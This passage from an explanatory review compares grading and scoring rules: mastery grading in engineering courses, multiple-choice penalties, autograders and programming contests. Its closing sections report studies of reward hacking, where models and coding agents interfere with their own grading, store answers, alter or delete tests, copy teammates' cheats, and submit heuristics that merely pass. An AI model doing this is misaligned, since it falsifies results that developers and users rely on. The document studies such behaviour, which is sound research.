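An error counted as minor only if it was a slip, such as bad arithmetic or a misread number, and the answer would have been right without it. In the plank problem, the weight $R$ on the right support satisfies $4R = 100$. A student who writes this equation but miscalculates $R$ as 20 gets 80%, and the student who answers 50 gets nothing. Graders at first gave credit only for correct answers. Students who thought they had made a minor error had to find it themselves and appeal for the 80%.

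The study ran for four semesters, with these numbers of students in each section.

| Semester | Instructor X | Instructor Y | Instructor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2016 | Traditional, 53 | Mastery, 40 | Mastery, 60 |
| Fall 2017 | Traditional, 107 | Mastery, 86 | |
| Spring 2018 | | | Mastery, 125 |
| Fall 2018 | Mastery, 100 | Mastery, 91 | |

Every section in a semester took the same final exam, and the team wrote new questions each semester. Over the first three semesters, the mean score (out of 100) was about 15 to 30 points higher in the mastery sections than in X's sections, and the median was 21 to 31 points higher.

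In fall 2018, X switched to mastery grading. The new class's mean was 19 to 25 points higher than those of X's two earlier classes, its median was 21 to 25 points higher, and it did as well as Y's class. This is the most persuasive part of the study because it shows that the earlier gap wasn't simply due to X being a weaker teacher. The researchers report significant differences only between X's two traditional classes and all the others. An easier exam that year is therefore also an unlikely explanation, since Y's students, who had mastery grading throughout, showed no significant improvement.

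### More than the grading changed

The mastery sections differed from the control sections in much more than the rubric. Their students could take ten or twelve midterm exams, counting retakes, instead of two, and kept their best score on each part. They didn't hand in homework, so they gained nothing by copying it. The instructors also taught them a written guide, called a Compass, for solving each type of problem.

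Any of these changes could have improved learning. Averill and colleagues write that the repeated exams probably played a large role by making students practise recalling and using the material. They also advise against introducing the stricter rubric on its own. Their experiment tested a whole course design, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from removing partial credit.

The researchers also didn't assign students to sections at random. They compared the students' earlier grades and found some statistically significant differences, which they considered too small to matter. The team that developed the method wrote and graded the final exams.

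The biggest problem with the size of the effect is that the team graded everyone's final by the strict rubric, which only the mastery students had worked under all semester. The mastery students' midterms were also structured like the final. The partial-credit students had learned to expect points for the right approach, so they had less reason to finish every problem or check for mistakes.

A strict rubric can also turn a small difference in knowledge into a large difference in scores. Suppose a problem has five steps and a conceptual error in any step earns zero. Students who get each step right 90% of the time will solve 59% of such problems, while those who get each step right 80% of the time will solve 33%.

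### Attempts to repeat the result

The Michigan State team found another large gap in dynamics, a course about moving objects. In *A New Assessment Model, Modified for Use in Dynamics*, Recktenwald, Bush and Averill (2020) used the strict rubric to compare a traditional section with a mastery section on the one problem their final exams shared. Students had to draw a diagram of the forces on an object and then write equations based on it.

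| How far the student got | Traditional (85 students) | Mastery (89 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagram | 51.8% | 4.5% |
| Right diagram, wrong equations | 21.2% | 27.0% |
| Right equations, minor error | 11.8% | 42.7% |
| Fully correct | 15.3% | 25.8% |

The researchers counted the last two groups as competent. These groups made up 68.5% of the mastery section and 27.1% of the traditional one. Homework still counted towards the grade in the mastery section, so the method can't require ungraded homework.

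However, most of the gap comes from the force diagram, which the mastery instructor had strongly emphasized in class. Among students who drew the diagram correctly, 72% of the mastery section and 56% of the traditional one were competent, but only 27% of the mastery section and 32% of the traditional one had a fully correct answer. The mastery students had also entered with better grades in two related courses. The researchers acknowledge that comparing two sections on one problem is not a complete study.

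A study at Cornell University found much less. Ritz, Dimiduk and van Paridon (2020), in *Effect of Mastery-graded Exams on Student Outcomes in Statics and Mechanics*, used Michigan State's strict rubric in one of two sections of a similar course. They graded every student's final exam twice, once with that rubric and once with ordinary partial credit.

| Grading of the final exam | Mastery section (93 students) | Traditional section (114 students) | p-value |
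|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 67.5 | 63.9 | 0.128 |
| Strict | 51.5 | 46.0 | 0.051 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Under strict grading, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 11 points, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit but not a benefit of 15 to 30 points. An experienced lecturer taught the mastery section and a novice taught the other, which should if anything have favoured mastery grading. Strict grading widened the gap, as the five-step example would suggest, but by only 1.9 points.

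The Cornell version was weaker than the original. It had two midterms instead of four or five, and the first came in the sixth week. Students could take each midterm up to three times, but only within eight days, and they could retake only part of it. Ritz and colleagues think the result differed mainly because there were fewer exams. If they are right, frequent exams may explain much of the result at Michigan State.

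*Adapted Mastery Grading for Statics* (Craugh, 2017) compared 47 mastery-graded students with 180 traditionally graded ones at the US Naval Academy in statics, the study of forces on objects at rest. This time the final exam used ordinary partial credit, so the traditionally graded students were the ones who had practised under its rules. The two groups scored about the same. Among students who had entered with weaker grades, those under mastery grading seemed to do better, but Craugh didn't test whether this could be chance.

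The cleanest comparison is Harsy and Hoofnagle (2020), *Comparing Mastery-based Testing with Traditional Testing in Calculus II*, in which one professor taught all six classes and changed only the exams. The mastery classes had 53 students, who could retry each topic on later exams, and the traditional classes had 43.

*Mastery-Based Testing in Linear Algebra* (Swanson, Bingham and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mastery students scored slightly higher on average on a common final assessment with strict grading, but the difference wasn't significant. A study of this size would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about one time in three. It would almost certainly detect a difference of a full standard deviation, the effect size that Recktenwald and colleagues report from the original Michigan State course.

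The large gains therefore come from one university, which combined mastery grading with many extra exams and a new way of teaching. Elsewhere, mastery students did about as well as other students or slightly better. None of these studies varied partial credit while keeping the number of exams and retakes the same.

### Who changes how they study

Even if scores barely move, strict grading might change how students work. In *Mastery Learning in Engineering* (2014), Sangelkar, Ashour and colleagues surveyed 175 students at Penn State Erie about a similar scheme in statics. On a five-point scale, students gave an average rating of 4.3 to the statement that they went back and solved problems they had got wrong in mastery-graded courses, compared with 3.6 or 3.7 for other courses. The mastery scheme required students to retake every failed problem, so they had an obvious reason to do this.

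The survey also gives weak evidence that the habit lasts. Among students who had moved on to later courses, 60% said the mastery course had made them more likely to work at getting the right answer. These are self-reports, and there was no control group.

The Cornell students gave a more mixed picture. Five said they now finished practice problems they would once have left nearly complete. But in one focus group, most students said they put off the homework until the week before the exam and then did it with the solutions open, the kind of studying the scheme was meant to discourage.

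Some students also planned around the retakes. The first part of each Cornell exam had no retake, so one student at first studied "only enough to know I could get through section one" and prepared for the rest later. Mastery students at Cornell reported working on the course about 4.9 hours a week outside class, compared with 6.0 in the traditional section. Mastery students in the calculus study also reported studying less. Strict grading doesn't seem to work by making students study longer, though it could change how they study.

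How much students change their study habits may depend on how much time they have. Elby, in *Collaborative Research*, describes preliminary interviews with students under the Michigan State scheme. Students who were keeping up with their work shifted from absorbing procedures towards understanding what they were doing. Those with several jobs or trouble in other courses changed their habits little or not at all, largely because they had no time for appeals and retakes.

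Course grades at Michigan State show a similar split. *The Differing Impact of a New Assessment Framework on Student Success*, which covers 1,275 students, reports that mastery grading had little effect on the grades of A and B students. Students who would normally get a low C either changed how they studied and passed, or scored well below 50% and had to repeat the course. The researchers presume that these students had relied most on partial credit.

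This seems to conflict with the Naval Academy result, in which the weaker students appeared to benefit most. One difference is that Craugh required students to discuss their mistakes with her before a third attempt, and her timetable left time after class for retakes. Perhaps weaker students adapt to strict grading when they get help and time, but neither study tested this.

### Later courses and unfamiliar problems

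If partial credit rewards memorised solutions, students should struggle later, when they need the method for something new. Baisley and Hjelmstad (2024), in *Student Performance on Statics Problems in Deformable Solids*, tested 814 students at the start of the course that follows statics. On average, they solved about three of eight statics problems, though some rushed or guessed because the test was multiple-choice and counted for little. The study shows that passing a statics course is a poor guarantee of being able to do statics later, but it didn't compare grading rules, so it doesn't show that partial credit is the cause.

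The best evidence on how grading affects performance in a later course comes from Boise State University. *Effect of Competency Grading in Statics and Mechanics of Materials Course* (Davis, 2023) describes a course in which construction management students had to pass a separate problem on each of twelve basic skills, with repeated attempts allowed. In a later course on concrete and steel design, these students earned an average grade of 2.61 out of 4, compared with 2.06 for students who had taken the earlier course under traditional grading.

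The difference was statistically significant, and strict grading hadn't just kept weak students out of the later course, since about 90% of students passed the mastery version, compared with 82% for the traditional version. But the published percentages fit a traditional group of only 16 students, who earned one A, two Bs, eleven Cs, one D and one F. A different instructor had also taught that group. Davis notes that teaching improved during the study and that instructors were more lenient during the COVID pandemic, both of which would favour the mastery group. Davis had also chosen the twelve skills with the instructors of later courses, so the mastery students may have been better prepared because their course covered more of what they would need.

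Older research on mastery learning is more favourable. Harsy and Hoofnagle cite a 1990 review by Kulik and colleagues in which students in mastery programmes did better on final exams in 62 of 67 studies. The benefit was larger after eight weeks. Mastery programmes often include self-paced study or tutoring for students who fail a test, so this is evidence more for repeated testing with support than for withholding partial credit.

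There is less evidence on unfamiliar problems. Michigan State's final exams used new questions, so students couldn't pass by reciting old solutions, but the questions were of types the course had taught. Cornell's students took a separate test of statics concepts at the beginning and end of the semester, and the two sections improved by similar amounts. None of these studies gave students a type of problem their course hadn't covered, which would be a stronger test of transfer.

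### The case for partial credit

Strict grading throws away information about what a student knows. In the dynamics course, a student who left one force out of the diagram but did everything else correctly could earn 90% under traditional grading. The strict rubric gave that student zero, the same as a blank page. There is good reason not to call the answer competent, because an engineer who forgets a force may design something that collapses. But the student clearly knows most of the method, and a teacher needs to see that to decide what to explain next.

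Partial credit also limits how many points students lose for minor errors. The Michigan State rubric keeps some of this protection by giving 80% for such errors, and the Penn State scheme gave 90% for them on a first attempt. Even so, in the Penn State survey, 51 of the 103 complaints from students then taking statics were that one little error could make a whole problem wrong. Another 22 were about inconsistent grading, including where instructors drew the line between a minor error and a failed problem.

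Consistency is usually an argument against partial credit. *Mastery-Based Testing in Undergraduate* (2019) notes that even a single grader struggles to award it consistently from one exam to the next, and that teachers often feel they should give some points for anything relevant. A strict rubric requires fewer judgements, but each has a larger effect on the score. At Michigan State, classifying an error as minor or conceptual could change a student's score on a problem by 80 points.

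Partial credit also gives students who can't finish a problem a reason to write down what they know. The strict rubric requires complete working too, but gives no credit to a student who gets stuck halfway. Penn State had to deduct 15% for a problem left blank on the first attempt, because some students were working on one problem and saving the other for a retake.

Retakes also make strict grading fairer, because a student who fails a problem can learn from it and recover the points. Ritz and colleagues conclude that without extra attempts, partial credit has to be more generous than their strict rubric allowed. This matters for courses with time for only one or two exams.

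The strongest objection to partial credit concerns how graders often award it. Ritz and colleagues describe a problem about a twisted shaft that students can't solve with the usual force-balance equations alone. A student who never notices this can still earn substantial credit by writing down some of the equations such problems generally need. The medical rubric that favoured a dangerous dose had the same flaw. A grader could instead give partial credit only to students who recognise what kind of problem it is. Unfinished solutions could still earn credit, but a memorised one would earn nothing unless it fitted the problem.

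## How do other scoring rules change what students do?

In a worked-problem exam, the grader decides what an unfinished solution is worth, so students can only estimate how many points it will earn. Multiple-choice tests, automatic graders and programming contests score answers by exact rules, as a reward function does. Changing such a rule can change scores even if students do nothing differently. It can also change how students answer or what they learn. There is plenty of evidence about the effects on scores, some about how students answer, and almost none about what they learn.

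### Guessing on multiple-choice tests

If a test counts only right answers, a student who guesses blindly among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, while a student who leaves the question blank earns nothing. Guessing therefore always pays, as it does for a language model trained with a binary reward. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty $c$ for each wrong answer. A student whose answer is right with probability $p$ then expects to score

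$$p - (1-p)c$$

With $k$ options, a blind guess has $p = 1/k$, and its expected score is zero when $c = 1/(k-1)$. For four options, $c$ is a third of a point. The table shows the expected score from guessing after ruling out some of the four options.

| Wrong options ruled out | No penalty | Penalty of 1/3 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |
| One | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.33 |
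| Two | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |

Under the one-third penalty, a student who can rule out even one option should guess. Under the one-point penalty, students should answer only when they are more than 50% sure. A student who has narrowed the choice to two options therefore has no reason to answer, and may score zero, the same as a student who knows nothing.

When wrong answers are penalised, cautious students leave blanks even where a guess would help them, so their scores partly reflect willingness to take risks. *Empirical Option Weights for Multiple-Choice Items* notes that researchers using similar models of test-takers have reached opposite conclusions about the best size of penalty. Removing the penalty may not produce much guessing. Andra and Magnano analysed maths questions from entrance tests at the University of Turin and found no evidence of systematic guessing when only right answers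 counted.

### Credit for partial knowledge

Elimination scoring asks students to cross out the options they believe are wrong. In the usual version, each wrong option crossed out earns one point, and crossing out the right answer costs $k-1$ points. A student who can rule out two of four options crosses out those two and earns two of the three available points, without having to gamble on the rest. A student who crosses out $m$ options at random expects

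$$\frac{k-m}{k}\,m + \frac{m}{k}\,(m-k) = 0$$

The first term covers the cases in which the right answer survives. In the others, the student earns $m-1$ points and loses $k-1$.

The size of the deduction strongly affects how well guessing works. *More "Oust The Incorrect"* describes a gentler rule, under which a student who crosses out the right answer only drops to zero for that question. With five options, crossing out two at random then earns an average of 1.2 of the four points, or 30%, compared with 20% for a blind guess on an ordinary five-option question.

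Bradbard and Green (1986), in *Use of the Coombs Elimination Procedure in Classroom Tests*, tried elimination scoring on five tests with 29 statistics students. They found that it reduced guessing, and did so more as the term went on, so the students seem to have adapted to the rule with practice. They also simulated the same tests under ordinary scoring. Elimination gave slightly more reliable, or consistent, scores, but reliability didn't improve further as guessing declined. This is evidence that the students changed strategy, but the class was very small, and the results don't show whether the students learned more statistics.

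Under confidence scoring, students report how likely they think each option is to be right. To encourage honesty, the scoring rule has to give honest reports the highest average score. Suppose a student thinks three options have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the score is the percentage placed on the right answer, an honest report scores $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$ on average. Placing everything on the first option scores 0.6 on average, so students learn to exaggerate their confidence.

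A quadratic rule fixes this. If a student reports probabilities $r_i$ and the right answer is option $a$, the score is $2r_a - \sum_i r_i^2$. For a student whose real beliefs are $q_i$, the expected score is

$$\sum_i q_i^2 - \sum_i (r_i - q_i)^2$$

The second sum is zero only when the report matches the beliefs. An honest report still earns 0.46, but putting everything on the first option now earns 0.2.

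*Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items* (Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys) compared right-or-wrong scoring with two methods that credit partial knowledge, one based on probabilities and one on ranking the options. Both were more reliable than right-or-wrong scoring in a vocabulary test and in an experiment that controlled how much people knew.

A larger comparison, *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo, 1997), was less favourable. It tested separate groups of people in four subjects under seven methods and used six criteria to compare the results. People used each method's special features surprisingly heavily, so the rules clearly changed how they answered. But no method was best across all subjects. More able people also judged their own knowledge better and could therefore gain more from these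 methods, which means the scores partly measure skill at self-assessment.

### Half marks for predictable mistakes

*The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) calculated expected scores under six ways of answering and scoring multiple-choice questions. Under all six, a student who believes something false scores lower on average than one who knows nothing and guesses. This seems harsh on a student who used the right method but made a mistake at the end.

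Some teachers therefore write wrong options that match common mistakes and give partial credit for choosing them. Lord (2022), in *The benefits of writing machine-graded final exams*, did this for about half the questions in three engineering mechanics exams at Virginia Tech, giving 50% credit for each of those options.

| Course | Students | Mean score, right or wrong | Mean score, with partial credit |
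|---|---|---|---|
| Statics | 602 | 66.3% | 70.8% |
| Deformable bodies | 158 | 49.7% | 54.5% |
| Structures | 152 | 57.9% | 64.4% |

The two columns are different scorings of the same exams, so the increase can't come from a change in how students worked. The extra information was also modest, since reliability rose only slightly in each course (from 0.848 to 0.860 in statics, for example) and the correlation with students' written midterm exams didn't change significantly.

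In *Correcting grade deflation caused by multiple-choice scoring*, Baranchik and Cherkas (2000) also rescored a semester of tests taken by 181 precalculus students. Partial credit raised the average course grade from 1.38 to 1.92. Grading everyone more generously to reach the same average would have given 90% of the students the same grade as partial credit did. For the other 10%, the grade depended on which wrong answers they had chosen.

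Giving partial credit for a wrong option also gives students who know about the rule more reason to guess. If one of three wrong options earns half a point, a blind guess among the four options scores 0.375 points on average instead of 0.25. A student with a real misconception may outscore one who knows nothing, if the misconception leads to the credited option. Whether that is fair depends on how well the teacher has separated slips from misunderstandings, and designers of rubric rewards face the same problem.

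*Offering Partial Credits in Exams Created Using Blackboard Quiz Pools* (Zhou and Hekman, 2023) describes engineering exams in which a computer marked numerical answers right or wrong. Students could upload their working afterwards, and instructors gave partial credit for minor calculation errors. In the end-of-semester survey, 29 of 33 students agreed that partial credit had motivated them to spend more time and effort preparing. The Michigan State researchers believed the opposite about their own students. But most of the 101 students in the three courses didn't reply, and Zhou and Hekman had no comparison group to show whether students actually studied or learned more.

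A different kind of test lets students keep choosing until they find the right answer, with less credit for each extra try. *Partial Credit in Answer-Until-Correct Multiple-Choice Tests Deployed in a Classroom Setting* (Slepkov and Godfrey, 2019) lists improved learning among the benefits of this format. If students do learn more, it may be because they leave every question knowing the answer, which a teacher could tell them without giving partial credit.

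### Resubmitting until the tests pass

Automatic graders for programming courses run a student's program on a set of tests and report a score, usually within minutes. Students who can resubmit can use the grader to find their mistakes instead of checking their own work. *Stop the (Autograder) Insanity* (Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues, 2021) quotes a teacher who saw a student "clicking until green without even reading the question".

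The researchers studied their own software engineering students at the University of British Columbia, who worked in pairs on an assignment with 42 tests. Pairs could ask for a grade every 12 hours and kept their best one. They also earned marks for how much of their code their own tests covered, but this coverage often lagged behind their grades. The researchers took this as a sign that students were relying on the grader to check whether a change had worked, and described them as "learning the grader, not learning the concepts".

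The following semester, the researchers added a permanent penalty equal to half of any drop in a pair's grade. A pair whose grade fell from 89 to 87 would lose one point from its final mark, even if it then fixed the program. The researchers did not penalize the largest drop.

| | No penalty (163 pairs) | Penalty (137 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions per pair | 8.96 | 4.62 |
| Submissions that lowered the grade | 8.5% | 2.0% |
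| Pairs with at least one drop | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Mean grade | 92% | 82% |

The table probably overstates the change in behaviour. In the first semester, the researchers counted every version that a pair uploaded, because they couldn't tell a request for a grade from partners sharing unfinished work. When they introduced the penalty, they also removed the 12-hour wait, stopped giving marks for test coverage and supplied some basic tests that students could run themselves.

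The students' own accounts support a change in strategy, though. In response to an open question about whether the penalty had affected their work, 163 of 241 students said they had been more careful, and 83 said they had tested their code more.

The penalty also created a safe answer. Suppose a pair with a grade of 92 has written a change that will add five points if it works but lower the grade by 20 if it breaks something. Without the penalty, submitting costs nothing because the best grade counts. With it, a failure costs ten points, so submitting is worthwhile only if

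$$5p > 10(1-p)$$

which means the pair must be more than two thirds sure. Twelve groups reported that they had stopped at 90–95% because another attempt seemed too risky. In fact, none of them had yet had a drop, so the forgiveness rule would have let them try once for free. The students were responding to the rule as they understood it.

A potential-based bonus would avoid this problem, because a student whose program got worse and then recovered would regain everything lost. The permanent penalty instead discourages any risky change, including one the student would have learned from.

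The fall in the mean grade is harder to interpret. The penalties averaged only 1.45 points per pair, so they can't account for most of a ten-point fall. Since the median hardly moved, most of the fall must have come from pairs with low grades. Baniassad and colleagues suspect that free resubmission had been inflating grades and that the new grades measured understanding better. It is equally possible that weaker students had learned from the feedback and now got less of it. A later exam without the grader could have distinguished these explanations, but the researchers didn't give one. They also couldn't compare the quality of the students' own tests, because many pairs never uploaded them.

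### All or nothing, with retries

Programming contests have used both binary scoring and partial credit for decades. *Structure, Scoring and Purpose of Computing Competitions* (Cormack, Munro and colleagues, 2006) describes the rules of the main ones. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students have five hours to solve a set of problems. A program counts only if it passes every test, and teams may resubmit a rejected program. The team that solves the most problems wins, and ties go to the team with fewer penalty points. Each solved problem adds one penalty point for every minute from the start of the contest until it was solved, plus 20 for each earlier rejected attempt at it.

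These rules give no credit for a program that passes most of its tests, but they don't always reward careful checking. A team that is 80% sure of its program has a 20% chance of losing 20 points, so submitting at once loses four points on average. Checking for ten minutes loses ten points on that problem alone. Submitting at once is therefore better, unless a bug would take much longer to find and fix after a rejection than before submission. Binary scoring with small penalties for retries can therefore also encourage people to use the grader as a tester, although the grader reveals much less this way than it would by reporting a percentage.

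TopCoder, an online contest, penalizes mistakes more heavily. Contestants don't learn whether a program passes the full tests until the coding phase is over, and a program that fails scores zero. Rivals can also read the program and earn points by finding an input that breaks it.

### Wrong programs with high scores

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, gave partial credit instead. In the early 2000s, a typical task was worth 100 points, divided among its tests, and a program earned the points for each test it passed, which is a pass-rate reward. Contestants got no results until the session was over, so they couldn't improve a program by trial and error.

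In *On the Suitability of Programming Tasks for Automated Evaluation*, Forišek (2006) searched three years of the contest's tasks for incorrect methods that were easy to program and scored well on the official tests.

| Task | Incorrect method | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Find a rectangle containing a given number of points | Search until time has nearly run out, then print the best rectangle found | 80 |
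| Choose parts of a network with the most links | Take the largest pieces first, or flip a coin between two likely answers | Over 90 |
| Plan a postman's route past a list of points | Take the shorter next step every time except once | 45 |
| Win a game played with two heaps | Make the heaps equal whenever possible | 70 |

For most of these tasks, Forišek knew of contestants who had submitted the same method or a similar one. On the rectangle task, several others submitted a correct method that was too slow for the largest inputs. They scored about 40 points, half as many as the incorrect search. Pass rates ranked these programs in the wrong order, much as they did for the failed programs that Li and colleagues studied.

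Some of the tasks had badly chosen tests, but for others no choice of tests could have helped. One of Forišek's examples is finding the smallest number of colours needed for a map in which neighbouring regions must differ. Four colours are always enough, and it is easy to check whether one or two will do. A program can solve those easy cases correctly, flip a coin between three and four for the rest, and pass about half of the remaining tests however they are chosen.

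Organisers of the Polish olympiad dealt with programs that guess by grouping the tests and giving points only for passing a whole group. Suppose a map-colouring task has 20 tests, and the answer to each is either three or four. The table compares a program that chooses between them by coin flip with one that uses a correct method but fails one test because of a small bug.

| Scoring | Coin-flipping program, on average | Correct method, one test failed |
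|---|---|---|
| 5 points per test | 50 | 95 |
| 25 points per group of five tests | 3.1 | 75 |
| 100 points for passing all 20 | 0.0001 | 0 |

Grouping tests removes nearly all the credit for luck and keeps most of the credit for a near miss. Forišek noted that it works less well if the bug affects a test in every group, since the correct method then also scores zero. The Lithuanian olympiad also grouped its tests, and a human evaluator re-marked 160 programs from 2008. *Credibility of automated assessment in Lithuanian informatics Olympiads* warns that grouped tests can misjudge good solutions.

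*The IOI is (not) a Science Olympiad* (Verhoeff, 2006) reports that incorrect programs had earned 32% of all the points awarded for one IOI task and 50% for another. Wouter van Leeuwen, a master's student, calculated this by reading and retesting the submissions and giving zero to every program he found to be wrong. In the second task, cutting marble slabs with the least waste, the official tests had missed 57 incorrect programs altogether.

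These percentages are an upper limit on the credit that went to bad methods, because van Leeuwen's rule also removed points from good methods with small bugs. Verhoeff objects that test results can't be used to distinguish the two, since a contestant may fail a test after misreading the problem, choosing a bad method or making a typing error.

### Points for solving an easier problem

In 2010, the IOI divided every task into subtasks of increasing difficulty. Under IOI 2010's *Competition rules*, a program earned the points for a fixed-score subtask only by passing all of that subtask's tests. The rules don't include a reason for the change, but the change addressed a complaint Forišek and Verhoeff had made four years earlier.

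A subtask is usually a smaller version of the same problem, such as one with short inputs. In the pairs task, brute force would earn and deserve full marks on a subtask with short lists, because it solves that subtask correctly. A contestant can also submit the brute-force program and then spend the remaining time on the full solution, but a model writing a single answer has to choose between the two.

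Partial credit is still essential in this contest because full solutions are rare. IOI's *Statistics* for 2012 show that only 2 contestants, or 0.64%, fully solved the task Pebbling Odometer, but the average score was 29.5 out of 100. If only full solutions had counted, the average would have been 0.64 and nearly everyone would have tied at zero. On four of that year's six tasks, fewer than 8% of contestants earned full marks. Contestants might have divided their time differently under a binary rule, but that probably would not have led to many more complete solutions.

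Not every contest gives points for special cases. Graders at the International Mathematical Olympiad mark each solution out of seven. As Cormack and colleagues describe the scale, a solution with a small mistake earns five points, significant progress earns two, and busy work, including working through special cases, earns nothing. A nearly complete proof earns three points more than a good start, so starting many problems without finishing them is a poor strategy. But this scale requires expert graders who can recognise progress, whereas a computer can mark subtasks.

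Subtasks have since affected the choice of problems too. IOI's *ISC procedures and policies* list "subtaskability", the number of varied subtasks a problem allows, among the criteria for selecting tasks. IOI 2025's *Contest Rules* still allow partial scores on some subtasks.

The 2010 rules also gave contestants at least five chances per task to see their results on the official tests. This helps keep a good solution from losing points to a small bug, and the limit leaves little room for trial and error.

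The contest evidence is therefore strong on how scoring rules affect scores and reasonable on how they affect strategy, since contestants did submit the kinds of heuristic that per-test points rewarded. The evidence on how they affect learning is only opinion. Forišek worried that giving full marks to programs that fail only rarely would encourage students to write such programs in their careers. Cormack and colleagues point out that the big contests influence what students practise and what schools teach, so any effect of the scoring rule could spread well beyond the contestants. Researchers could test the effect on learning by having one group of students practise with per-test points and another with subtasks, then counting how many new problems each group solves completely.

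## Does all-or-nothing scoring avoid the problem?

A program can pass every test without solving the task. The 57 incorrect marble-cutting programs that passed the olympiad's official tests would have earned full marks under an all-or-nothing rule too. Test results are a proxy however a designer combines them, so Skalse and colleagues' theorem about hackable proxies also applies to all-or-nothing scoring.

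If a program gives a wrong output on a share $f$ of inputs, it passes $n$ randomly chosen tests with probability $(1-f)^n$. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes ten such tests about 60% of the time. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a task are correct, 10% are wrong on 5% of inputs, and the rest never pass the tests.

| Number of tests | Attempts that pass every test | Share of those that are wrong |
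|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0% | 86% |
| 50 | 1.8% | 43% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 6% |

With ten tests, six out of seven rewarded programs are wrong, and each gets the same advantage as a correct one. Test writers don't pick inputs at random, and one well-chosen edge case can be as effective as a hundred ordinary tests, but only if someone thinks to include it.

An agent with access to a computer may also get a full pass without solving the task, by finding the answer or interfering with the check. A cheat that works with probability $c$ earns $c$ on average. Since failed attempts earn nothing under a binary reward, the safe-answer formula reduces to $p > c$. If a cheat works 90% of the time, an honest attempt must succeed more than 90% of the time to earn more. A binary reward therefore gets rid of safe answers only if there is no reliable way to cheat. Where there is one, cheating should be most common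 on the hardest tasks.

### Training with a loophole left open

In a controlled experiment, researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems. They rewarded correct programs and gave a small bonus for the right format. Some copies trained in an environment with a flaw that let a program interfere with its own grading. The instructions didn't mention the flaw.

Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the flaw in 0.09% of its answers. Within about 80 to 100 training steps, cheating programs outnumbered correct ones in every run. On test problems, the trained copies cheated in 79% of their answers, and another 14% were correct but included an attempt to interfere with the grading. Copies trained without the flaw almost never cheated.

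The model wrote 256 programs per step, so at the starting rate of 0.09% it would have produced the cheat about once every four steps. If no honest attempt solves the problem, that cheat is the only success in its group of 16, and GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, the same as for a lone correct program.

This is a clearer case of proxy chasing than anything in the pass-rate experiments on contest problems. It shows that withholding partial credit doesn't prevent proxy chasing once a cheat can earn full credit. It isn't evidence that binary rewards are worse, because the same cheat would have earned full credit under a pass-rate reward, and the researchers didn't compare the two.

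Detecting cheating did help. When an accurate detector triggered a penalty, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved at least as many problems as the copies trained without the flaw. Discarding the flagged attempts instead of penalising them worked slightly less well, and cheating rose to 0.9%. Less accurate detectors still reduced cheating, but they also penalised honest programs, and the model became worse at programming.

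### What finished agents do

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark that measures cheating by agents after training. It tested three commercial coding agents on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, in a folder where they could read and edit most of the tests. The researchers held back up to ten tests per problem without telling the agents. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the agents' answers divided as follows.

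| Answer | GPT-5 (Codex) | Claude Sonnet 4 (Claude Code) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Gemini CLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Stored answers or altered tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic that can't solve the general problem | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the tests after running them | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Outright cheating was rare, and the heuristic programs are more informative about scoring rules. One of Claude's programs solved small inputs properly and printed 0 for all large ones, on the guess that 0 was usually right. Of Claude's 30 heuristic programs, 24 failed at least one visible test, three passed those but failed a hidden one, and three passed every test. A binary reward with hidden tests would have given nothing to 27 of the 30, while a pass-rate reward would have given credit to any that passed some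 tests. This is an advantage of all-or-nothing scoring, but about one in twenty of Claude's programs that passed every test was still not a solution.

The other nine problems had faulty tests, which rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The agents stored answers on four, three and two of these problems. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the safe-answer formula, since a program without stored answers has little chance of passing a faulty test.

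These agents are more than a year old. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) tested frontier models on unseen software problems, in an environment built so that the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find the answer anyway. The attempts clustered on the hardest problems, and some models tried more specialised methods when simple ones failed. Gui argues that models learned to do this during reinforcement learning, in environments where the answer did leak. The loophole experiment makes that plausible, but Gui tested finished models, so the study can't show where the behaviour came from.

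Cheating inflates pass rates a good deal when answers can leak. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts at hacking exercises by 22 models. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed without cheating. The strictest warning Kouremetis tried cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when warned. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an audit in which the coding company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful fixes as the result of looking up a known solution.

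Figures like these also matter for research on scoring rules, where researchers use full passes to judge whether a model has solved a task. Leaked answers are less of a worry in the comparison by Li and colleagues than for software agents, because the small models they compared wrote contest programs and had no repository to search.

Agents can also pick up cheating from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that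 had seen an empty record. No training took place between the two problems, so this transfer differs from the kind reinforcement fine-tuning aims for.

### Solving the task because the grader wants it

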